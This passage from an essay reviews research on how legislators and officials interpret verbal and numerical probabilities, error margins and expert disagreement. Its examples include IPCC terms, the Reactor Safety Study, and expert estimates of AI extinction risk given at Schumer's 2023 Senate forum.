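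The pattern also holds beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's mean reading of "very unlikely" as 41%, though a few very high answers could have raised it. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Readings also vary by language. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

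The participants in these studies were members of the public and were not deciding on legislation. Legislators may read official reports more carefully, or have staff who do. But Kent's colleagues, who wrote intelligence estimates for a living, disagreed about what a phrase meant even though they had approved it themselves.

The scale is also too coarse for rare catastrophes, even when read carefully. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 0.9% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, although the first is 9,000 times as large. The ranges also overlap, so a 3% risk is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If AI researchers adopted the scale, the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI scientists would become "very unlikely", which many legislators might take as a reason to move on to other issues.

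Part of the problem is that the IPCC's definitions don't match ordinary speech. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) derived new ranges from how Americans use the terms, with "very unlikely" covering anything up to about 15% and "very likely" anything above about 65% or 75%. They then compared these ranges with how British and Australian participants read the terms. About a quarter of the readings fell within the IPCC's ranges, and between 40% and 50% fell within the new ones. Better definitions would help, but about half of readers would still understand the terms differently.

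Other institutions have made matters harder by defining the same words differently:

| Institution | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 0–33% | 66–100% |
| US National Intelligence Council | 20–45% | 55–80% |
| UK Defence Intelligence | 15–20% | 55–70% |
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% |

The American and British definitions are the ones Ho and colleagues listed in 2015, and NATO's date from 2016. A member who sat on both a climate committee and an intelligence committee could see a 60% chance described as "about as likely as not" in the first and "likely" in the second.

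### Words, numbers or both

If definitions in a table don't work, an expert can put the number in the sentence. The psychologists David Mandel and Daniel Irwin tested whether the word is still useful once the number is there. They analysed answers from 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, recruited online, who had just read NATO's table of probability terms. Each participant then read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. It gave the probability that half of them would survive or, in some versions, that half would die. The probability appeared as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the word's numerical range, such as 60–90%, or as both. Participants then estimated the probability that the analyst meant to convey.

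Among people who saw only words, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Many participants answered fifty-fifty, which can mean an even chance or "I don't know". About one in ten of those who saw only words gave 50% as both the lowest and the highest probability the analyst could have meant, as if they could not connect the word to a number. Excluding everyone who answered about 50% moved the medians into NATO's ranges, but the estimates were still less extreme than those of people who saw only numbers.

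People who saw a range understood the forecast much better than those who saw only a word, and adding the word to the range made no measurable difference. Unsurprisingly, readers who saw "60–90%" usually gave an answer between 60% and 90%. The poor understanding among people who saw only a word is more telling, because everyone had read a table of terms a few moments earlier.

Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations could drop the words. Budescu recommends keeping them and always adding a numerical range, partly because some readers prefer words. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, since the combined format did as well as numbers alone. However, Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment on the side effects of a cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" appeared with it.

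Several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Experts have reason to prefer words, which come more easily than numbers and are harder to prove wrong. A witness who called a disaster "a real possibility" can defend the phrase whether or not the disaster happens, but one who said 80% will have more to explain if it doesn't.

### Do numbers make people reckless?

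Some people who accept that numbers are clearer still consider them dangerous. They fear that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement, so that an official who would hesitate over "likely" goes ahead at "65%". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts in a memorandum that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood.

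Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, drew three predictions from this objection. Numbers might make people more willing to approve a risky action. They might strengthen whichever view the evidence already favoured, making good plans look better and bad plans look worse. Or they might make people less willing to wait for more information.

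The researchers tested the predictions on 407 officials in two American military education programmes, at the National War College and Air University. Of these, 62% were US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, 13% were foreign officers and 25% were civilians from bodies such as the State Department and the intelligence agencies. They also ran the experiments online with 3,017 members of the public.

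One group of 208 officials read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each proposal came in a promising, a middling or a bleak version. The other 199 officials read only the middling version of the hostage rescue. In that story, the militant group ISIS is holding three American aid workers in Syria, and analysts give five probabilities:

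| Event | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected compound | Likely | 65% |
| If they are there, special forces can rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% |
| ISIS wounds or kills US soldiers | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid wounds or kills civilians | Unlikely | 35% |
| If the raid fails, ISIS kills the hostages | Almost certainly | 95% |

Each official saw either the words or the numbers, chosen at random. Both versions stressed that the judgements were subjective and were based on incomplete information. Officials then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information.

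The 199 officials who read only the hostage story were more cautious when the risk was given in numbers. Average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Each difference is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), which is a moderate effect.

The results for support were much weaker across the other proposals:

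| Group | Proposals | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 199 officials | Hostage rescue, middling version | −0.81 |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middling version | −0.92 |
| 208 officials | All proposals and versions | −0.10 (no clear effect) |
| 1,458 members of the public | All proposals and versions | −0.45 |

The evidence that numbers make officials less willing to back risky action therefore comes mainly from one story, although the effect appeared in both groups of officials who read it. The evidence against the illusion of rigour is broader. Numbers did not consistently raise support for acting in any group. They did not make promising plans more attractive, and they had the largest effect on middling plans, not bleak ones. The 208 officials were also more willing to gather information when they saw numbers.

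Friedman and colleagues do not know why numbers reduced support. One possible reason is that numbers let a reader combine the steps. The raid succeeds only if the hostages are at the compound and the soldiers get them out, and the probability of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. A reader told instead that the first is "likely" and the second "very likely" may think the raid has a better chance than that.

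Alternatively, the words may have conveyed a lower risk than the numbers. Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean 16%. An official who read it that way would have seen much less danger to civilians than one who read "35%". In that case, people given numbers would have been more cautious because those given words underestimated the risk. This explanation is uncertain, because the Illinois volunteers put "unlikely" at 33%, close to the story's 35%.

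#### Near-zero risks and elected members

The experiment doesn't show how people react to very small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophes. Friedman and colleagues rounded their figures to multiples of 5%, so no official saw a 1% risk, let alone one in a million. Someone who becomes more careful on reading "35%" might dismiss "1%" as practically zero.

It also leaves open what caution would mean in a legislature. For the officials, the cautious choice was to delay a raid. A legislator considering limits on AI could think it cautious to pass them because the technology is risky, or to wait because the law would be costly. If numbers make people want more information, an expert who says 10% might prompt an inquiry instead of a bill.

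None of the participants held elected office. But the public responded much as the officials did, so the effect does not seem to depend on military training. This is a modest reason to expect a similar effect among legislators.

#### What happens to the person giving the number

A second experiment found a drawback for the expert giving the estimate. The 208 officials and another 1,561 members of the public judged how likely 35 statements were to be true. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants answered in percentages, and half chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".

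Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap among the public was 11%. The percentages were too extreme, averaging 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases. Friedman later found overconfidence among NATO officials, and these results suggest that using percentages makes it worse.

The size of the gap depends on how the researchers turned phrases into numbers for scoring. Under one alternative method, it shrank to 6% among officials. Most of the gap also came from people who scored poorly. Without the worst-scoring quarter of officials, it fell to 5%, and among the better-scoring half there was no clear difference. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct much of the problem.

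A committee that insists on a percentage may therefore get a clearer but less cautious answer, especially from a witness with little practice in forecasting. It could make this less likely by asking for the figure in writing some days before the hearing, so the witness has time to reconsider.

### Can members of parliament use the numbers?

Numbers help only if the listener can work with them. Two surveys asked UK members of parliament for the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, and 40% answered correctly in the first and 52% in the second. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, 45% in the first survey and 32% in the second answered 50%, which is the chance of one head from one toss.

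An MP who makes that mistake may also struggle when an expert breaks a catastrophe into steps. Suppose a witness says that a disaster requires three things to go wrong in sequence, each with a 50% chance if the previous one has happened. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, but an MP who doesn't multiply these probabilities could think it is 50%.

Accuracy may also vary by party and by when MPs were elected, though the subgroups are small. In 2011, 47% of Conservative MPs and 77% of Labour MPs answered wrongly, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?* Ten years later the parties were almost level, with 50% of Conservatives and 53% of Labour members answering correctly. Among MPs who entered Parliament between 2001 and 2009, 68% were right, compared with 38% of those elected in 2019. About three-quarters of MPs in the first survey said they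 were confident with numbers, far more than answered the coin question correctly.

The coin question tests whether someone can combine two probabilities, so an MP can fail it and still understand that a 10% chance is greater than a 1% chance. A correct answer also doesn't show how well an MP would judge a p(doom), where the hard part is deciding how far to trust the person who gives it. MPs can also ask a researcher to do the arithmetic before a vote. Part of the improvement over the decade may come from the switch to an online survey, since, as Masters points out, such changes can shift results by themselves.

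Poor numeracy is also a weak reason to use words instead of numbers. The former Treasury adviser described officials removing percentages from ministers' papers as too technical, presumably in the hope that words would be easier to follow. But in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, less numerate people were worse overall at recovering the meaning of the forecast, and nothing in the results suggests that using words made up for this.

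### One risk, three descriptions

Suppose an expert believes there is a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic within ten years that would cost the world $10 trillion. She could tell a legislature that the chance is "1%" or "1 in 100", or that the pandemic is "unlikely". All three are true, at least if "unlikely" is used as it is on the IPCC's scale, but they can lead to different decisions.

If experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, a legislator can multiply that by a loss of $10 trillion to get an expected cost of $100 billion, then compare it with the price of better laboratories and vaccines. She can also round 1% down to zero and ignore the risk.

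"1 in 100" means the same as "1%", but it explicitly mentions the one bad case and may be harder to round down to zero. The listener also needs to know what the 100 refers to. For floods, it might be years on the same river. For human extinction there is nothing to count, and the listener may mistake a judgement for a record of past cases. Listeners can also get comparisons wrong, because "1 in 1,000" contains a larger number than "1 in 100" but is a smaller risk. Neither Mandel and Irwin nor Friedman and colleagues compared percentages with frequencies, so their experiments cannot show which form would win more votes for a precaution.

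"Unlikely" covers any probability from 0 to 33% on the IPCC's scale, so the legislator can't calculate a single expected cost, only a range from zero to $3.3 trillion. The word also draws her attention to the pandemic not happening, whereas "a small probability" draws it to the pandemic happening. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, found that positive phrases like this one conveyed about the same probability as the IPCC's negative ones but led people to make more cautious decisions in a role-playing task.

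A legislator could therefore overestimate the probability that "very unlikely" refers to and still do less about the risk. If she takes the phrase to mean 33%, her estimate is more than three times the IPCC's upper limit, yet the wording encourages her to plan for the 67% chance that the disaster doesn't happen. Correcting only her estimate could lead her to do even less, because she would think the risk was lower and still be focused on the disaster not happening.

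The choice between "unlikely" and "a small probability" may also affect how much a legislator trusts the science. In eight experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people inferred less agreement among scientists when they read negative terms such as "unlikely" (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 2025). Two witnesses who both put the risk at 1% could therefore give a committee different impressions of how much scientists agree, and a witness who wants a particular vote can choose the phrase that favors it without saying anything false.

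## Ranges, error margins and false precision

A witness who says "10%" instead of "unlikely" gives legislators a number they can calculate with, but it may look more exact than the witness's knowledge justifies, a problem called false precision. Adding a range or margin of error helps only if it is wide enough and legislators take it into account.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US government announced that a person living near a nuclear power plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. A little over three years later, its nuclear regulator told Congress that it did not consider the underlying study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

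The study was the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. Commercial reactors had too short a record to show how often such accidents happen, so Rasmussen's team divided possible accidents into chains of smaller failures, such as a broken pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start. If engineers know how often each part fails, they can combine those rates into a probability for the whole chain.

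The method can badly underestimate risk if failures share a cause. Suppose two pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fire disables both, the real risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times as high. An analyst who overlooks the fire will get the wrong answer, even if they calculate it to many decimal places.

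#### Congress and the unfinished study

Congress was meant to use the study from the start. Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent three congressional chairmen a policy statement tracing the study's history. According to Hendrie (1979), the Atomic Energy Commission told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in August 1972 that the study would inform its recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million.

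In 1974, with the study unfinished, the House debated extending the act to 1987. Representative Teno Roncalio proposed extending it only to 1979 and lost 267 to 138. The League of Conservation Voters complained in *Nuclear Liability* (1974) that members had to set the limit for over ten years without knowing Rasmussen's results.

Under the final bill, the extension would take effect 30 days after the Joint Committee gave Congress an evaluation of WASH-1400, unless Congress voted within those 30 days to disapprove the extension. The House agreed to this version by 376 to 10, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 931*. President Gerald Ford vetoed it, objecting in *Vetoing H.R. 15323* (1974) that Congress was asking for his approval "before it has given its own". He did not object to the liability provisions.

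A legislature had nearly made a law depend on its reading of a risk estimate, but the bill named no probability at which the extension should fail, so members could have interpreted the study as they liked. LCV's *Nuclear Liability* (1975) records that the House also voted 217 to 176 against removing the liability cap. None of these records shows that an accident probability changed anyone's vote.

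#### The Lewis report

The NRC took over regulation in January 1975 and published the final study that October. Its press release gave the one in five billion figure and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977, the NRC responded by setting up a review group of seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

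The group reported in September 1978. It praised the method and called the study a substantial advance, but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that their error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated" because the study team had too little data on many failures, could not quantify failures with a common cause, and used some questionable statistics. Lewis also said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure he had greatly understated the uncertainty.

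The group found that the executive summary did not emphasise the uncertainties enough and could give readers misplaced confidence in the estimates. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the report. A member of Congress who read only the summary would therefore have seen falsely precise estimates and few of the study's warnings.

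#### What the regulator withdrew

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings and withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff who compared nuclear power with other risks had to point out how uncertain the study's overall results were.

This was only a partial withdrawal. Replying to a letter of 23 January, the NRC maintained that it had not withdrawn its support for the study, although it had accepted the Lewis report. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or to rank possible accidents where the data were good enough. Such comparisons can be right even when the absolute figures are wrong. If an analyst makes every probability ten times too high, the ranking stays the same, though it may change if some errors are larger than others. Today the NRC gives this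 kind of risk assessment a major role in regulation, alongside engineers' judgement.

By then the NRC's own staff had been leaving out the warnings too. In March 1979 Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC staff lawyer, sent a licensing appeal board an internal survey of how his colleagues had used the study. The survey found few cases in which the study had played a substantive part in licensing. But most of the staff's correspondence on the subject did not properly qualify the uncertainties, and at least one critic argued that relying on the study had contributed to "faulty representations to the Congress".

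A study can understate its uncertainty and still overstate the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the Reactor Safety Study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If that is right, a legislator would have been correct to distrust the study's margins but wrong to infer that reactors were more dangerous than it claimed.

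Rasmussen's team at least had failure rates for pumps and valves, but experts who estimate the chance of extinction from AI have no comparable data, so their error margins should presumably be even wider.

### Do people discount imprecise estimates?

An honest error margin has no effect if legislators ignore it. The more uncertain an expert's estimate is, the less a legislator should move towards it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether people in international aid do this.

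Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were government officials, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. The officials are appointed, but Vivalt and Coville point out that more senior policymakers often lack time to read research and may depend on briefings from such officials. Legislators often lack time too, and may depend on their staff in much the same way.

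Participants considered an imaginary programme meant to raise school enrolment. They assigned probabilities to ranges of possible effects, which showed the researchers both what they expected and how uncertain they were. They then saw two study results, randomly presented with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that is wider when the estimate is less precise. After seeing the results, participants assigned probabilities to the ranges again.

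Vivalt and Coville add an error term, λ (lambda), to the formula for the best weight on advice:

k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the result + λ)

Here k is the weight a person gives to a new result, and λ is her error in judging the result's variance. If λ is zero, she updates correctly. If λ is positive, she treats the result as less precise than it is, and if λ is negative, as more precise.

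Suppose an official's prior has a variance of 4. She sees one precise study with a variance of 1 and one imprecise study with a variance of 16, each considered separately:

| Error in judging variance | Weight on the precise study | Weight on the imprecise study |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| λ = 4 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| λ = −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

With λ = 4, the gap between the two weights shrinks from 0.60 to 0.28. The official weights precise and imprecise evidence too similarly, which is called variance neglect.

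The last row uses the survey's median λ and shows a different mistake. The typical participant reacted too strongly to new results, as if they were more precise than they were. The evidence for variance neglect is weaker. In one of three tests, participants clearly didn't reduce the weight they gave new results enough when intervals were wide. The other two tests showed no clear effect, and one pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

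Vivalt and Coville then simulated how a typical participant would respond to six studies. The simulated participant ended up 95% sure that the programme's effect lay within a range 2.2 percentage points wide. Correct updating from the same prior would have given a range of 3.2 points, so the participant's range was 31% too narrow. The simulation also included participants' tendency to respond more to good news than to bad. The researchers caution that the exact figure depends on the starting beliefs and the number of studies.

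Participants did respond to imprecision in another part of the survey, where 308 of them divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals around the results for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave research 5.7 points more. A legislator who reacted similarly to an imprecise estimate of the probability of catastrophe might fund an inquiry before passing a law.

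A newer experiment suggests that government officials may care less about precision than aid workers do. In *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025), 156 policy professionals chose between programmes backed by different kinds of evidence. Aid workers would accept an estimated effect 5.1 percentage points smaller in exchange for an interval of ±1 point instead of ±10. Officials would accept one 1.2 points smaller, though the true figure could be zero. The estimates are too noisy to establish that the two groups differed.

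#### Two ways of showing precision

Vivalt and Coville found two presentations that made people respond more to the evidence. One added the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the possible values, to the confidence interval. In the main survey, participants who also saw this range put about 0.1 more weight on the new information when estimating a temperature. The extra detail did not necessarily make their estimates more accurate, but it could help when an audience tends to ignore evidence. This finding also fits the result from Paris, where showing a dot for every climate model on the chart moved policymakers closer to the forecast, except in the catastrophic range.

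The other was to replace the confidence interval with the sample size that would give the same precision. Vivalt and Coville tested this on 877 online workers, who had 100 tokens to bid for research results that could help them win a bonus:

| Result on offer | Ideal bid | Bid when shown a 95% interval | Bid when shown the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise | 39.8 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Least precise | 4.9 | 17.4 | 14.6 |

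People who saw sample sizes were better at telling good evidence from poor, but they still bid far too little for the best results and too much for the worst. Many also seemed to misunderstand confidence intervals. They paid more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, although both contained the same information.

Apart from the temperature question, these tests were about the effects of aid programmes, and none was about disasters. The more successful presentation would also be hard to use for a p(doom), because an expert's judgement about extinction has no sample size. The number of experts surveyed is a poor substitute, since a thousand of them can share the same mistaken assumption.

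#### Choosing the convenient end of a range

A range lets people pick the figure that suits their views. Suppose a report puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 20%. A legislator who opposes regulation may assume the true chance is near 1%, a supporter may assume it is near 20%, and both can cite the report.

Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found this kind of motivated reasoning in three studies, reported in *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017). When the researchers gave a range without explaining which values were most likely, people's motives and worldviews influenced which values they thought most likely. The effect was smaller when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. The participants were not legislators, who have stronger motives than most people to pick a convenient number. An expert who gives a range should therefore also give her best estimate and say whether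 the ends are much less likely than the middle.

### Confidence in a probability

Two people can give the same probability for very different reasons. Someone about to toss a fair coin has good grounds for putting heads at 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election may also give each of them 50%, but an hour of reading could change that estimate greatly.

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use "confidence" for how sound a basis an analyst thinks she has for her probability. They divide it into three parts:

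- how reliable the available evidence is
- how widely reasonable people's estimates would differ
- how much the estimate might change with further study

The distinction between probability and confidence can affect a decision. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was virtually certain that it belonged to a weapons programme, but analysts had not found the programme's other parts, so he could offer this judgement only with low confidence. By Hayden's account, quoted by Friedman and Zeckhauser, Bush decided against a strike because low confidence made it hard to argue that the threat was imminent.

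To test whether officials use such information more generally, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 people at the US National War College in August 2016. Most were American military officers, 32% were civilians from national security agencies and 12% were foreign officers. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. Each story included a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a particular compound, and a line on each of the three parts of confidence. The researchers randomly varied the probability and the three lines.

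Support for acting depended on the probability, on how much the analysts disagreed and on whether further study might change their estimate. The reliability of the evidence had a less certain effect on support, but it influenced how the officials judged other aspects of the decision, especially how hard it would be to defend in public.

The officials also rated how strongly they favoured gathering more information first, on a scale from 1 to 7:

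| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts barely disagree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officials were clearly less inclined to wait only when the analysts mostly agreed and further study was unlikely to help. When the analysts disagreed, officials wanted more information even after reading that it probably wouldn't change the estimate. Experts also disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI, so if legislators think as these officials did, they may keep asking for more studies long after studies have stopped being useful.

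However, the officials were appointed, and in these scenarios acting meant using force or restricting travel. A legislator may see inaction as the greater risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that a survey cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision, so the effects may differ in size in practice.

#### When a range should change the decision

Whether it makes sense for legislators to wait depends on what they could learn in the meantime. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a law that would prevent it costs 5. Experts put the chance of the catastrophe at 10%, but this is the average of 1% and 19%, which are equally likely to be the right figure.

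If Congress must decide now, the range doesn't affect the decision. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 10 and the law costs 5, so the law is worth passing, just as it would be if every expert were sure of 10%.

Suppose a study could show which figure is right. If the answer is 1%, Congress skips the law and accepts an expected loss of 1. If it is 19%, Congress passes the law at a cost of 5. The average of the two is 3, so the study saves 2 units compared with passing the law at once. Waiting is worthwhile if the study and the delay together cost less than 2. If no study can settle the question, the width of the range does not justify waiting.

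Most people, however, dislike vague odds. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, a preference known as ambiguity aversion. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that most decision theorists consider this preference misguided, although people can have ethical reasons to demand solid evidence before a government harms someone.

Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested participants at the Paris climate conference for *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020) and found that they generally disliked unknown probabilities. This finding doesn't show how legislators would vote on measures against a catastrophe. A legislator who dislikes vague odds might vote for a law to reduce a poorly understood danger, or against it because the law's own effects are just as uncertain.

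### How the question produces the number

Some of the precision in an expert's estimate can come from how the question is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of human extinction. In its separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in odds.

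A Forecasting Research Institute researcher wrote in the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the gap surprised the researchers too. The cause is uncertain because the odds version not only used a different scale but also included examples of very rare events, which may have led people to give very low probabilities.

One commenter suggested that many people believe extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and then look for a number that sounds right. People often see percentages in election forecasts, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, so 1% already sounds tiny. They see odds in lotteries, where one in a million is normal. On this view, the survey's two very different numbers reflect the same vague belief.

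The scale can also distort a definite belief. Suppose ten committee members all put a risk at 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, but their form accepts only whole percentages. Nine write 0%, and one writes 1% to avoid ruling the risk out. The average answer is 0.1%, ten times what every member believes, and the median is 0%.

This happens because there is no room below zero for errors in the other direction. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* discusses a similar "end-of-scale effect", along with evidence that people tend to overestimate rare events. Asking about a tiny risk may add to the problem. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggests that people ignore such risks by default but give them too much weight once someone raises them.

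The question format may affect experts less. The institute's employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought that most experts already had considered views and that skilled forecasters were more fluent in probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect on experts could still be large. If asking for odds instead of percentages lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 2% would become 1 in 50,000. A survey that asked experts only for percentages cannot rule this out.

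Statistical margins do not capture this problem. The tournament's results included a 95% confidence interval for each group's median estimate of extinction risk. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the group's median opinion. Among the skilled forecasters, the top of the interval was only about twice the bottom, which makes the risk look well understood. With four times as many forecasters, the interval would be about half as wide, even if none of them knew anything more about extinction.

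The format also matters when someone passes the number on. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage, such as 5%, than as a frequency, such as 1 in 20. The survey found the reverse when people gave their own estimates, with odds producing far lower ones. An advocate could therefore collect estimates as percentages, which may make them higher, and present them to legislators as frequencies, which may make them sound more alarming.

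A committee can check how stable an expert's estimate is by asking for it both as a percentage and as a "one in X" chance, preferably some days apart. If she first says 1% and later says one in a million, her second answer implies an expected loss 10,000 times smaller than her first. The committee should then ask how she arrived at each figure before using either to justify a budget.

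## When experts give contradictory probabilities

A committee that calls several experts may hear probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, faced this problem on 6 December 2023, when he asked a group of experts for their p(doom).

### Seventeen answers in the Senate

Schumer hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums", the eighth of which covered long-term risks and doomsday scenarios. According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), he began that session by giving each of the 17 participants thirty seconds or less to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability at most kinds of task). Two other senators joined him and his three co-hosts for at least part of the session.

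In Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, one participant called the discussion "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely or people declined to give one. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a probability in the double digits but saw little use in being exact. He told Miller that the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette would both be unacceptable. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave no number and compared the risk to other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

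Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because people are still deciding what will happen and aren't "just trying to predict the weather". He also recalled that several participants had answered zero and that nearly all of them had a financial interest in AI.

As participants described it, the question had no end date and didn't define doom, so the answers would have been hard to compare even if everyone had responded.

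None of the numbers appears in Schumer's public statements. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and mentioned no probabilities. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- AI has great promise but also poses immediate and long-term risks.
- Competition among open-source developers could improve safety, if the leading companies become more open.
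- Guardrails must prevent a race to the bottom.
- Research on alignment, which means making AI act as people intend, is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help to make it happen.

Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both accept the last point, though it would make little sense to anyone who answered zero. The closing statement doesn't mention that the participants disagreed about the size of the risk, but Schumer may have drafted it before he heard their answers, so the omission doesn't prove he ignored them.

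He told reporters that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected. This suggests he changed his mind about the experts, but not necessarily about the risk. He declined to give Axios his own p(doom). Senator Todd Young, one of the co-hosts, told the Washington Examiner for its article *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them.

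This is rare evidence about sitting legislators, but it comes from one private meeting and rests on prepared statements and participants' memories.

### How far apart the estimates are

The most widely quoted figures come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports four questions about extinction or something like it:

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
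|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, since AI could also destroy humanity while under somebody's control. Its probability should therefore be lower, but the median and mean estimates were both higher. Each respondent saw only one of the first three questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers to them. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

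AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's organisers, argues that the main finding is robust because the four versions got similar answers. The medians are similar, but the means range from 9% to 19.4%, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranges from 38% to 51%.

The researchers also disagreed widely with each other. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%.

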